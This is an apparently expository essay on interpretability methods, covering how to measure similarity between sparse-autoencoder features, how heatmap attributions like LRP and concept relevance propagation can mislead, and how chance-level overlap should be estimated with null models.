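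The causal cosine is the same in all these coordinate systems because $\Sigma$ changes along with the directions. This is an advantage, but it doesn't make the causal cosine the true distance, because a cosine that similarly used the covariance of the activations would also be the same in every coordinate system and could rank the pairs differently. Park and colleagues' choice depends on their assumption about independent concepts. The causal cosine also gives a rare word as much weight as a common one, and it describes a feature's direct effect on the logits, while a feature in a middle layer can also have large indirect effects through later layers.

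Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, work out how an invertible change of coordinates affects an SAE. If every activation $x$ becomes $Bx$, each decoder direction $d$ becomes $Bd$ and each encoder direction $e$ becomes $B^{-\top}e$. Every feature then still fires on the same inputs with the same strength. Co-activation therefore stays the same under any invertible change of coordinates, while the two ordinary cosines are guaranteed to stay the same only under rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling. Because encoder and decoder directions transform differently, judging whether a feature's own two directions are close also requires a metric.

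How much this matters depends on which part of the model the SAE is applied to. In standard attention, one can multiply all of a head's queries by an invertible matrix and its keys by the inverse transpose without changing any dot product between them, though some ways of encoding word order allow fewer such changes. Yao and colleagues point out that the angle between two key vectors therefore depends on the choice of coordinates and gives no information about the model's behaviour. This change has no effect on the residual stream, the running sum of all the layers' outputs, where researchers train many SAEs. SAE training also measures reconstruction error with ordinary distance, so that metric has already shaped the features. Decoder cosine is a sensible default there, though it is still a choice.

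### Agreement between two SAEs

The choice among the four distances would hardly matter if they agreed in practice. The best evidence for agreement comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), which compares the features of two SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, one with 768 features and the other with 1,536. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, decoder cosine and the similarity of the features' activations each accounted for 87% of the variance in the other (R² = 0.87). In one pair with a decoder cosine of 0.99, both features fired strongly on the same inputs and promoted similar next words.

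Low cosines were also informative. The larger SAE had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the nearest features in the smaller SAE had decoder cosines of only about 0.3 with it. On inputs where this feature fired, reconstruction error rose by 0.589 for the smaller SAE and 0.293 for the larger one, so the smaller SAE seems to lack a feature for the phrase.

Leask and colleagues then added features from the larger SAE to the smaller one, one at a time. A feature whose best match had a cosine below 0.7 usually reduced the reconstruction error. Features with closer matches tended to increase it, because the combined SAE now represented the same information twice. This is good evidence that decoder cosine measures something real, but the threshold isn't universal, and they used 0.4 for SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B.

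The comparison was also between two SAEs, while a feature map usually shows only one. Two SAEs trained on the same activations are likely to learn the same feature. Within a single SAE, the sparsity penalty discourages two features from firing together, so features with similar decoder directions may fire on different inputs. The R² of 0.87 could therefore be much too high for neighbours on an ordinary map.

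### Disagreement in models of cells

Decoder cosine and co-activation gave very different results in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026). The study covers Geneformer and scGPT, which each learned from gene activity in roughly 30 million individual cells and process genes much as a language model processes tokens. Kendiukhov trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on every layer of both models. Each Geneformer SAE had 4,608 features in a 1,152-dimensional space, and 32 of them could fire at once.

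UMAP plots of the decoder directions showed only clouds with no visible structure, and the mean cosine between directions was 0.0007. Positive and negative cosines cancel in that mean, which makes it less informative than it seems. The mean absolute cosine was between 0.033 and 0.040 in Geneformer's layers, compared with about 0.024 for random directions. Most pairs were nearly perpendicular, but a few close pairs could exist without changing either mean much.

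Kendiukhov also calculated PMI over about 4 million gene positions, linked the features that fired together significantly more often than chance, and clustered the resulting network. This produced 141 groups, or modules, across Geneformer's 18 layers and 76 across scGPT's 12. Six modules in Geneformer's first layer corresponded to familiar biology, including the cell cycle, immune signalling and metabolism.

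The decoder directions barely reflected these modules. Cosines averaged only 0.075 standard deviations higher for pairs in the same module than for pairs in different modules. If the cosines follow a bell curve, a random pair from the same module would have a higher cosine than a random pair from different modules about 52% of the time.

This seems to contradict the finding by Li and Michaud's team that co-activation groups in Gemma-2-2B matched the decoder geometry far better than chance. But both results could reflect a weak relationship. With 4,608 features in eight equal modules, there are so many pairs of features that even a difference of 0.075 standard deviations would be about 80 standard errors from zero if the pairs were independent, which they aren't.

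Each Geneformer layer has only 6 to 12 modules, which together contain at least 96% of its features. As Kendiukhov acknowledges, it would be hard for a feature not to share a module with many others. Clustering algorithms can also find groups in random networks, so the modules' match with known biology is better evidence that they are real than the fact that an algorithm found them.

The two distances differed even more between layers. Only 2.5% of the features in Geneformer's first layer had a match in the next layer by decoder direction. But a first-layer feature for mTORC1 regulation had a PMI of 9.55 with an autophagy feature five layers later, which means the two fired together about 750 times as often as chance predicts. mTORC1 is a protein complex that controls cell growth, and biologists know that it regulates autophagy, the process by which cells recycle their parts. A researcher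 who relied on decoder cosine would probably have missed the connection.

### Why nearby directions can be meaningful

Nearly perpendicular features can be related, then. Nearby directions can also mean several things, depending on why training placed them together.

One reason is that the features often occur together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress lists of words. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text, and the network had to recover the list after squeezing it into far fewer dimensions. If $w_i$ is the direction for word $i$, and $f_i$ is 1 when the word is present and 0 otherwise, the network's estimate is

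$$\hat{f}_i = \max\Big(0,\; |w_i|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j) f_j + b_i\Big)$$

When two words often appear together, a positive dot product between their directions helps the network. "December" is evidence for "Christmas", so the network can recover "Christmas" more easily if the two directions are close. The usual account of superposition instead treats the sum over other words as noise, which a network should minimise by keeping the directions nearly perpendicular. Prieto and colleagues found that seasonal words pointed the same way as the months they occurred with, and that the months themselves formed a circle. In 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words made the network's estimate for "Beatles" more accurate.

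How close two feature directions are also depends on how many dimensions the network has. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clear clusters on a UMAP map. With 800, the clusters were weaker, but adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, brought them back. The words occurred together equally often in every case, so two related features may be nearly perpendicular just because the model had room to separate them.

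Directions can also be close when the features occur together no more often than others. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to identify where one American city lies relative to another, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the data contained no co-occurrence pattern to copy. The network still learned the cities' coordinates, and a linear readout placed cities it hadn't seen in nearly the right positions on the map (R² = 0.98). Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the team kept only the directions for the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those directions. The network used the distance between two cities in this part of the space to compute its answers, so that distance was meaningful, but measuring co-activation would not have revealed it.

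A third possibility is that neighbouring features are pieces of one thing. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs to reconstruct points on a circle in two dimensions. Four features are enough to reach every point, but SAEs with more features slightly reduced their loss by covering the circle with shorter arcs, one for each feature. If 24 features are evenly spaced, neighbours are 15 degrees apart and have a decoder cosine of 0.97. Two features a quarter of the way round the circle have a cosine of 0, and two on opposite sides have −1. A researcher would have to follow a chain of neighbours to discover that all 24 belong to the same circle, because most individual pairs look unrelated or opposed.

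It isn't clear how often this happens in real SAEs. When Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in direction, which they consider more realistic, the SAEs stopped benefiting after about two features per dimension. They also looked for tightly packed neighbours in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and found few. In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 features had a decoder cosine above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE they examined closely, every such neighbour was dead: it never fired in more than 250 million tokens.

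### The case for decoder cosine as a test of redundancy

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, October 2026) argues that decoder cosine, rather than encoder cosine, should be used to find redundant features, which are different features that represent the same concept. It counts two features as redundant if their decoder cosine is at least 0.7.

Part of Zhang and Wang's argument is geometric. A layer's activations cluster around an average direction, so a feature whose encoder pointed that way would fire on almost everything. A feature that fires rarely needs an encoder nearly perpendicular to the average. They conclude that sparsity mostly determines encoder directions and that meaning has little to do with them. Their measurements don't support such a sharp distinction, because the median angle from the average direction was similar for encoders (88 to 93 degrees) and decoders (90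 to 94 degrees). A feature in GPT-2 Small that is perpendicular to one direction can also still point anywhere in the other 767 dimensions.

They also argue that training already removes redundant encoders. If two features have the same encoder direction, they fire on the same inputs with the same strength, so the SAE could replace them with one feature whose decoder direction is $d_i + d_j$. This would leave the reconstruction unchanged and lower the sparsity penalty. The standard training objective does not directly penalise similar decoders.

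This argument leaves out the offset $b_i$ in the encoder. Suppose two features share the direction $e$ but have offsets of −1 and −5. They fire with strengths 2 and 0 when $e \cdot x$ is 3, and with strengths 9 and 5 when it is 10. If their decoder directions differ, no single feature can reproduce their combined output. Even with equal offsets, merging doesn't always lower the penalty. Many SAEs keep decoder directions at length 1 and penalise the sum of the features' strengths. If two features are exact copies, the merged feature has to fire twice as strongly, so the penalty stays the same. Michaud and colleagues note that this kind of penalty does little to discourage duplicates.

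Zhang and Wang's data show that such duplicates survive. They recorded where the features in each pair fired, and compared pairs whose decoder directions were similar against control pairs that fired about as often but had a decoder cosine below 0.3.

| How the two features fire | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | Decoder cosine below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| On nearly the same inputs | 27.4% | 2.1% |
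| One mostly within the other's inputs | 16.1% | 1.2% |
| With partial overlap | 34.9% | 16.7% |
| On largely separate inputs | 21.6% | 80.0% |

Of all the high-cosine pairs, including those without a matched control, 29.9% fired on nearly the same inputs. A high decoder cosine makes such overlap much more likely, but most pairs above the threshold don't have it. The relationship is much weaker than the one Leask and colleagues found between two SAEs, though the measures differ and Zhang and Wang's pairs come from many kinds of SAE.

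Zhang and Wang also tested whether features with higher decoder cosine have more similar meanings. They had a language model label each feature, then measured how similar the labels were for 95,206 pairs from 136 SAEs. Label similarity rose with decoder cosine, with a rank correlation of 0.42, and the correlation was positive in 130 of the 136 SAEs. But the comparison didn't include encoder cosine, so it can't show that encoder cosine would have done worse. The language model also based each label on passages where the feature fired strongly, so the labels mostly describe when features fire, which the encoder determines.

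Zhang and Wang's strongest evidence is a pair of features that a search by encoder cosine would probably miss. In an SAE for the small language model Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder cosine is 0.74, but their encoder cosine is only 0.21. Adding either decoder direction to the model's activations after phrases such as "The committee's primary" raised the logit of "aim" as the next word, by an average of 0.56 for one direction and 0.61 for the other. Control directions had much less effect. Zhang and Wang use the term feature sharding for cases where several features add nearly the same vector in different contexts. However, they chose the word "aim" after an exploratory search, and similar effects on one word across 18 prompts don't show that the two features have similar effects in general.

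How close the same pair appears depends heavily on the measure of co-activation. In a sample of text, one feature fired 316 times, the other fired 57 times, and they fired together 7 times. Their Jaccard index is 0.019, which means they usually fire separately. But the sample contained at most 24,576 tokens, so we would expect only about one coincidence, or slightly more, by chance. The features therefore probably fire together several times more often than unrelated features would.

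Decoder cosine is therefore the better of the two cosines for finding sharded concepts, but a high value isn't enough to show that two features are redundant. When two features have similar decoders, deleting one loses little only if the other fires on the same inputs, and in most of Zhang and Wang's pairs it doesn't.

### Choosing a distance

None of the four is the true distance in the sense that parsecs are for stars. They answer different questions.

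| Distance | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | Do the features add similar vectors to the reconstruction? | When they fire |
| Encoder cosine | Do similar directions in the activations make them fire? | Their offsets and what they add |
| Co-activation | Do they fire on the same inputs? | What they add, and any inputs outside the sample |
| Causal cosine | Do they directly raise and lower the same words? | When they fire, and effects through later layers |

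In a perspective check, researchers have to specify the question before they look at the results. There are four distances and several ways to calculate co-activation, so a researcher who chooses among them afterwards can often find one that makes a favourite pair of features look close.

An auditor who suppresses one of two neighbouring "insecure code" features needs to know whether the other will still fire when the first doesn't. Measuring how often the two fire together on a wide range of code tests this directly. Decoder cosine similarity is more useful beforehand, for finding features that might have the same effect in situations the auditor hasn't tested. Pairs that have similar decoders but rarely fire together deserve the most attention.

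## When two attributions mark the same place for different reasons

Researchers can at least measure the angle between two features, because features have directions. A heatmap shows only locations, so when two heatmaps highlight the same part of an image, a reader can tell that the evidence came from there both times but not whether it was the same evidence. This problem arose with the chest X-ray model, because the collapsed lung and the tube could lie in the same bright patch.

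### How a heatmap adds up many routes

One common way to make a heatmap is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015. It starts with the score for one output, such as "dog", and passes that score backwards through the network until it reaches the pixels. Suppose unit $j$ receives an activation $a_i$ from each unit $i$ in the layer below, multiplied by a weight $w_{ij}$. The contribution of $i$ is $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, and $z_j$ is the sum of all the contributions to $j$. LRP divides the relevance of $j$, written $R_j$, in proportion to these contributions, and each lower unit adds up what it receives:

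$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

In this basic form no relevance gets lost on the way, so the pixels' scores add up to the output's score. (Practical versions modify the rule, partly because $z_j$ can be close to zero.)

The second formula discards information, because a pixel may feed hundreds of units and its score is only the total. For example, take two tiny models that each look at two pixels, $p$ and $q$, which are 1 when bright and 0 when dark:

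$$f = \max(0,\; 3p - q) + \max(0,\; 3q - p), \qquad g = \max(0,\; 2p + 2q)$$

When both pixels are bright, both models output 4, and LRP gives these scores:

| Route | Relevance of *p* | Relevance of *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Model *f*, first unit | 3 | −1 |
| Model *f*, second unit | −1 | 3 |
| Model *f*, total | 2 | 2 |
| Model *g*, its only unit | 2 | 2 |

The two heatmaps are identical. But each unit in $f$ responds to one pixel and responds less when the other is bright, while the unit in $g$ responds to total brightness. The negative scores, which are evidence against the output, disappear when the scores are added up. If $q$ goes dark, $f$ outputs 3 and $g$ outputs 2.

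Real networks combine far more routes. In VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, each of the last convolutional layers has 512 channels, and each channel applies one small filter at every position in the image. An ordinary heatmap of the classifier's decision can therefore be the sum of 512 different maps.

### One map per internal concept

In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) examine how a network assigned three photographed faces to the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60. All three heatmaps highlighted the eyes, but separating the maps by channel showed that the network had responded to different features. For the child, these were large irises and round eyes; for the young adult, the eyebrows and the amount of visible sclera (the white of the eye); and for the oldest person, heavy wrinkles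 on and around the eyelids.

Their method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), changes LRP in one place. It passes relevance back from the output to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of every channel except one to zero, and then continues to the pixels. For a chosen channel $c$, the rule at that layer becomes

$$R_{i \leftarrow j}(x \mid c) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, \delta_{jc}\, R_j$$

where $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if unit $j$ belongs to channel $c$ and 0 otherwise. Applied to model $f$ above, this produces the first two rows of the table. If all the relevance passes through the chosen layer, the maps for its channels add up to the ordinary heatmap, and the sum of one channel's map over all pixels gives that channel's share of the output.

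A channel's map still shows only where the channel detected something. To learn what it detected, Achtibat and colleagues search a large collection for the images in which the channel was most relevant to an output, and crop them to the relevant parts. A person then looks at the crops and names the concept. The label "wrinkles" is therefore a person's interpretation of some examples, with the same weaknesses as the label of an SAE feature.

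CRP can also reveal differences between channels that activate similarly. Achtibat and colleagues grouped VGG-16's channels by the similarity of their activations, plotted them with t-SNE, and examined four neighbouring channels that all activated on buttons or keys. On a picture of a remote control, two channels for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control", and one for keyboard keys counted against it. On a picture of a laptop, the signs of these three channels' relevance were almost reversed. The fourth channel had little relevance to either class and mattered more for "typewriter keyboard". Merging the four into a single "button" concept because they activate similarly would therefore combine evidence for an answer with evidence against it.

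The team also tested whether the extra detail helps people. Online workers, 25 for each type of explanation, judged whether a thick black border around an image had influenced a classifier. Workers given CRP maps and example images recognised the border's influence 89% of the time and correctly ruled it out 73% of the time when there was none. With Grad-CAM, a popular method that builds a coarse heatmap from one late layer, the figures were 75% and 53%. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, they were 54% and 50%, about the same as guessing. Yet the workers who used Integrated Gradients were the most confident, and those who used CRP found their explanations the least clear. Because the CRP group saw example images as well as separate maps, the study can't show which of the two helped more.

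Relevance describes how much each part of a network contributed to one result, but doesn't show what would happen if that part were missing. For example, the heatmap for a photograph of a safe highlighted a band that contained a watermark. Achtibat and colleagues switched off the 20 channels with the most relevance in that band, one after another, and found that the channels had helped the network recognise the safe but weren't necessary for it.

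### When a channel has more than one meaning

In its simplest form, CRP assumes that each channel represents exactly one concept. But one of the watermark channels responded to a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web as well as to the thin white lettering on photographs of safes, whistles and can openers. The label "thin white strokes" would cover all of these, but an auditor checking whether the network relies on watermarks needs to tell lettering from whiskers. If a watermark ran across a puma's face, the channel's map would combine the two, just as an ordinary heatmap combines channels. Superposition is a reason to expect many such channels.

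Several later methods try to separate the meanings. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) first looks for channels that are relevant to two or more classes. Two classes can share a single concept, as cars and buses share wheels, so the method then checks which of these channels hold two concepts. *CoE* (2025) breaks a unit's mixed concept into short verbal descriptions and selects the one that best fits the image. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) still uses the original assumption and treats every filter as one concept. It applies CRP to a network that takes DNA as input and has one output for each cell type, and maps which DNA bases contribute to each output through each filter.

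A concept can also be a direction that combines many channels. A common way to find one is to take the direction from a layer's activations on images without the concept to its activations on images with it. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found that concepts that often occur together get similar directions, such as "beard" and "necktie" in photographs of celebrities. When they adjusted the directions with a penalty on cosine similarity, the directions became almost perpendicular but distinguished images with and without each concept nearly as well as before. The closeness of the original directions therefore came at least partly from the photographs and from fitting each concept separately, and the network did not require it.

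*ConEx* (2026) turns concept directions into maps. It averages a direction over all positions to get one weight per channel, then highlights the places in a new image where the weighted sum of the channels is high. This step doesn't depend on any output class, so the map shows where a concept is present whether or not the network used it.

Two maps of the same image can also be answers to different questions. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, point out that fur texture might explain why a network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but not why it chose "dog" over "cat". An ordinary heatmap doesn't specify which class the chosen one is being compared with, so a reader has to guess. For maps that compare two classes, they propose blacking out the highlighted pixels in steps of 10% and tracking the gap between the two classes' probabilities.

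### Heatmaps of simple logic

Nobody knows exactly which pixels in a photograph a network needed, so it is hard to measure how often heatmaps are wrong. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, avoided this problem by training networks on logic problems. ("Saliency map" is another term for a heatmap of attributions.) They built 21 datasets from AND gates (true if all inputs are true), OR gates (true if at least one is) and XOR gates (which they defined as true if exactly one is), and added inputs that had no effect on the answer. They could then work out which inputs a correct answer required for every example.

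The study compared 14 attribution methods on small convolutional networks and transformers. Its 336 experiments used 404,880 networks, including copies that the researchers retrained to check the maps. The main results cover only networks that had learned their task perfectly, about three quarters of the originals.

A heatmap failed on an example if any necessary input scored below the highest-scoring irrelevant one. With both possible answers weighted equally, the average failure rate ranged from 26% for Integrated Gradients to 53% for one version of LRP designed for transformers. Standard LRP and Grad-CAM each failed on 46% of examples. No method consistently captured all the necessary inputs in any type of dataset, and all of them did poorly on XOR. The test was strict because a single misplaced input counted as a failure, but Schwenke and Atzmueller handled each method's negative scores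 in whichever way produced the fewest failures.

Some of the difficulty comes from giving each input a single score. If a model computes "A or B" and both are true, deleting either one changes nothing, so deletion gives both a score of zero, the same as an input the model ignores. Schwenke and Atzmueller argue that a simple explanation of an XOR gate with $n$ inputs needs scores for groups of $n$ inputs. Scores for pairs helped in some cases. When they used the transformers' attention scores as weights in a simple classifier, the classifier was right 76% of the time with scores for pairs of inputs, compared with 60% with scores for single inputs.

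Some of these apparent failures may describe the networks accurately. A network can classify every example correctly even if its numerical output shifts slightly with an input that shouldn't matter, and a heatmap that scores that input would then be accurate. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge this. They also expect XOR to be rare in photographs and text, where they think most classes resemble combinations of AND and OR. But redundancy, which hides evidence in the OR example, is very common in real data, above all in video.

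### Two heart-scan models

Doctors judge how well a heart pumps by its ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that leaves with each beat. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, studied two models that estimate it from 32 frames of ultrasound video. The models are R(2+1)D, a convolutional network, and VideoMAE, a transformer. Researchers usually check such a model by comparing its heatmap with an expert's outline of the ventricle. The overlap score is the fraction of the highlighted area that lies inside the outline.

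Even a meaningless map will overlap the ventricle to some extent. Han and Kim measured this chance level by scoring random maps in the same way, and got 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles fill less of the picture. On adult scans, VideoMAE's overlap was 3.55 times the chance level and R(2+1)D's was 4.20 times, or 18% higher, so the two models look similar.

The overlap score compares a heatmap with an outline, so it doesn't measure whether the prediction depends on the ventricle. To find out, Han and Kim replaced the ventricle in every frame with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the scan. (They didn't black it out, because a model might respond to a black patch.) They then did the same to a control region of equal area and compared the changes in the estimated ejection fraction:

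$$u = |\mathrm{EF}_{\text{ventricle replaced}} - \mathrm{EF}_{\text{original}}| - |\mathrm{EF}_{\text{control replaced}} - \mathrm{EF}_{\text{original}}|$$

A model might also rely on something real that the expert hadn't outlined. To allow for this, they separately replaced the part of the highlighted region outside the outline.

| | VideoMAE, adults | R(2+1)D, adults | R(2+1)D, children |
|---|---|---|---|
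| Overlap, as a multiple of chance | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.71 |
| Effect of replacing the ventricle, as a multiple of the control | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Cases where neither the ventricle nor the highlighted region mattered | 62% | 13% | 17% |
| Overlap in those cases, as a multiple of chance | 3.39 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| AUC of overlap as a predictor of dependence | 0.515 | 0.666 | 0.696 |

On adult scans, replacing the ventricle moved R(2+1)D's prediction six times as much as replacing the control region, but moved VideoMAE's only twice as much. In 62% of VideoMAE's cases, replacing neither the ventricle nor the highlighted region outside it affected the prediction. Yet the heatmaps for those cases overlapped the ventricle almost as much as VideoMAE's heatmaps did overall. Cases where the model used the highlighted region but not the ventricle were rare, at 3.3% for VideoMAE and 4.8% for R(2+1)D, so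 incomplete outlines can't explain the result.

The last row of the table shows whether a high overlap at least identifies the scans on which a model depends on the ventricle. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen scan with strong dependence has a higher overlap than a randomly chosen scan without it. Random guessing would score 0.5, so VideoMAE's overlap gives almost no information about dependence, and R(2+1)D's gives only a little.

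Han and Kim conclude that overlap ranks models correctly but understates the difference between them. But their results for children suggest that even the ranking is unreliable. R(2+1)D's overlap was higher for children than for adults, while its dependence on the ventricle, relative to the control, was much lower.

The measured effect of replacing the ventricle depended on how many frames Han and Kim changed. When they replaced it only in the two of 32 frames that have expert outlines, the effect was 0.95 times that of the control, and in 95% of cases nothing moved the prediction. That result alone would have suggested that the model didn't use the ventricle at all. Replacing it in all 32 frames raised the ratio to 2.0 and lowered the share of unmoved cases to 62%. With only two frames changed, the other 30 had contained enough information to make up for them.

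Random replacement adds noise, so the team repeated the measurement in two independent batches, $A$ and $B$, and estimated its reliability as

$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)}{\mathrm{Var}\big((A + B)/2\big)}$$

Reliability across the batches was between 0.90 and 0.98, where 1 would be perfect agreement. High reliability means that repeating the procedure would give nearly the same answer, but it doesn't show that the procedure is the right one. An experiment limited to two frames could be just as repeatable.

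Han and Kim used different attribution methods for the two models, Grad-CAM for R(2+1)D and a method based on attention and gradients for VideoMAE, which could explain part of the differences in overlap and AUC. The overlap figures also don't quite fit together, since three copies of VideoMAE had raw overlaps of 0.465, 0.520 and 0.505, which average about 3.0 times the adult chance level of 0.164 rather than 3.55 times. The team recommends reporting the AUC partly because it varied much less than overlap across these copies, but all three AUCs were close to the chance level of 0.5, so their stability doesn't make them informative.

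Replacing the ventricle is also an imperfect test of whether a model depends on it. The replacement destroys the ventricle's internal structure but leaves a patch in the same position, so a model that relied only on that position would appear not to use the ventricle. A model could also get equivalent information from the surrounding heart muscle. VideoMAE was also less accurate than R(2+1)D, with an average error of 6.82 compared with 4.69. It may sometimes estimate a value close to the average whatever the scan shows, in which case replacing any single region would change little.

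Even so, the effect of replacing the region inside the outline is separate evidence, because the heatmap played no part in choosing that region. The radial velocities that astronomers used to check their catalogue of binaries were separate evidence in the same way. A common alternative is to delete pixels in the order of their heatmap scores and watch the prediction fall. Han and Kim point out that this test starts from the heatmap's ranking.

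### Features grouped under one label

Researchers who trace computations inside language models have a similar problem with labels. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, describes a method that replaces parts of a model with a more interpretable stand-in and produces an attribution graph, which shows how the features active on one prompt contribute to each other and to the output. A graph can contain thousands of features, so researchers merge those that seem alike into a single "supernode". For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one supernode might contain features about Texas and another features that promote the word "Austin".

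Groups of neurons with similar labels can also have opposite effects. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) grouped neurons in the language model Llama 3.1 8B and had other language models label the groups. They then studied a prompt that led the model to give harmful medical advice in 28% of its replies. Switching off a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised that share to 88%, while switching off one labelled "medication safety deflection" lowered it to 0%. Merging the two because of their labels would have combined a group that restrained the harmful advice with one that it depended on. Each figure comes from only 50 replies, but the difference is too large to be noise.

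Arora and colleagues had already taken steps to keep opposing neurons out of the same group. They describe each neuron by two lists of numbers, one for how much each input token contributed to its activity and one for how much it contributed to each possible next word. Two neurons then have an input similarity $a$ and an output similarity $b$, both measured by cosine, with negative values set to zero. The method combines them as a harmonic mean:

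$$S = \frac{2ab}{a + b}$$

If the input cosine is 0.9 and the output cosine is −0.1, their ordinary average is 0.4, which suggests some similarity, but $S$ is 0. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14 to 20% for standard clustering methods. That is a good result, though the formula was designed to avoid grouping such pairs.

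Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a much simpler method. They asked a language model to sort features into supernodes based on short descriptions of the features. In one test, another language model had to pick out which of ten features belonged to a given supernode. It succeeded 93% of the time for the automatic groups, 67% for groups made by people and 22% for random ones. This mostly shows that the descriptions within a group resemble each other, which is likely when features are grouped by their descriptions.

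Their test on 100 two-step questions like the Dallas one is more informative. The method found a supernode for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 cases. Suppressing these supernodes made the correct answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely, so they affected the answer. But the method doesn't account for where in the model a feature is or what it connects to, and Patel and colleagues found that its labels were too coarse to capture how the model does arithmetic.

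In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) come close to a perspective check by looking at each feature on several related prompts before grouping it. On the Dallas prompt, one feature fired on "is" and looked like a detector for that word. On other prompts it also fired on "the" and "as", typically just before "capital". It apparently promoted "capital" as the next word, which couldn't have been learned from the first prompt alone.

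To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one US state and amplified those for another, then checked whether the model named the second state's capital. This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7% for random features from the same layers and 4.2% for features chosen for their influence in the graph without regard to labels. In a smaller test with 49 states, automatic groups succeeded 40 times, groups that included human labels 38 times, and random features never. Success on other subjects ranged from 77.8% for book authors to 18.9% for painters, with company founders at 41.7%.

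These results are strong evidence that the labels pick out features that matter for the answer. They don't show that every feature in a group does the same thing, since a few features could change the capital on their own while the others contribute nothing or work against them.

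## How much overlap chance alone produces

An SAE with 16,384 features contains about 134 million pairs, so some pairs will look close by chance under any distance measure. Like El-Badry and colleagues' shifted star catalogue, a null model for features should break only the link between the two members of a pair. It should preserve how closely the directions are packed and how often each feature fires.

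### Random directions

The simplest null model replaces every feature with a random direction. To find the typical cosine between two such directions in $d$ dimensions, take the first one as an axis. The cosine is then the other vector's coordinate along that axis. That vector has length 1, so its $d$ squared coordinates add up to 1, and each of them averages $1/d$. Positive and negative cosines are equally likely, so the average cosine is zero and the standard deviation is

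$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

In 768 dimensions this is 0.036. The cosines nearly follow a bell curve, so the largest of $n$ cosines will be close to the value $t$ that we expect only one of them to exceed:

$$n \, P\big(Z > t\sqrt{d}\,\big) = 1$$

Here $Z$ is a number drawn from a standard bell curve. For 16,384 comparisons, $t$ is 3.84 standard deviations, or about 0.14. For all 134 million pairs, $t$ is about 0.20. A cosine of 0.14 is strong evidence of real proximity if someone chose the pair in advance, but about what we would expect between a random direction and its nearest neighbour in a dictionary of this size.

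Real dictionaries contain many more extreme cosines than chance alone would produce. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2, an image model with 768-dimensional activations. Some features formed tight clusters, and others pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts. One explanation they suggest is that the activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the SAE uses more features for those directions.

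Two unrelated features in the same crowded region will have a higher cosine than two random directions. The random-direction null is therefore too lenient, because it underestimates accidental closeness and lets too many pairs pass as real. If vectors come from a bell-shaped cloud centred on zero, with variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ along its principal components, the standard deviation of their cosines is roughly

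$$\sigma \approx \frac{\sqrt{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_d^2}}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}$$

With equal variances, the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$ again. If instead 20 of the 768 components share half the variance equally and the other 748 share the rest, the standard deviation rises to 0.11, and the largest of 16,384 cosines will be nearly 0.4. A cosine of 0.3 is more than eight standard deviations from zero under the random-direction null, but with these unequal variances a typical vector would have dozens of unrelated neighbours at least that close.

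A shared average direction raises chance overlap further. If a quarter of every vector's squared length lies along one common direction, the average cosine is 0.25. *Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs* (2026) points out that cosines between random pairs can be strongly positive for this reason even when the rest of the variation is spread over many dimensions. Researchers can subtract the average before comparing vectors, or include it in the null.

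A fairer null draws random directions from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this, estimating the covariance from 100,000 tokens. This null concentrates along the same directions as the activations, but it can't reproduce small, tight clusters.

### Shuffling and rotating

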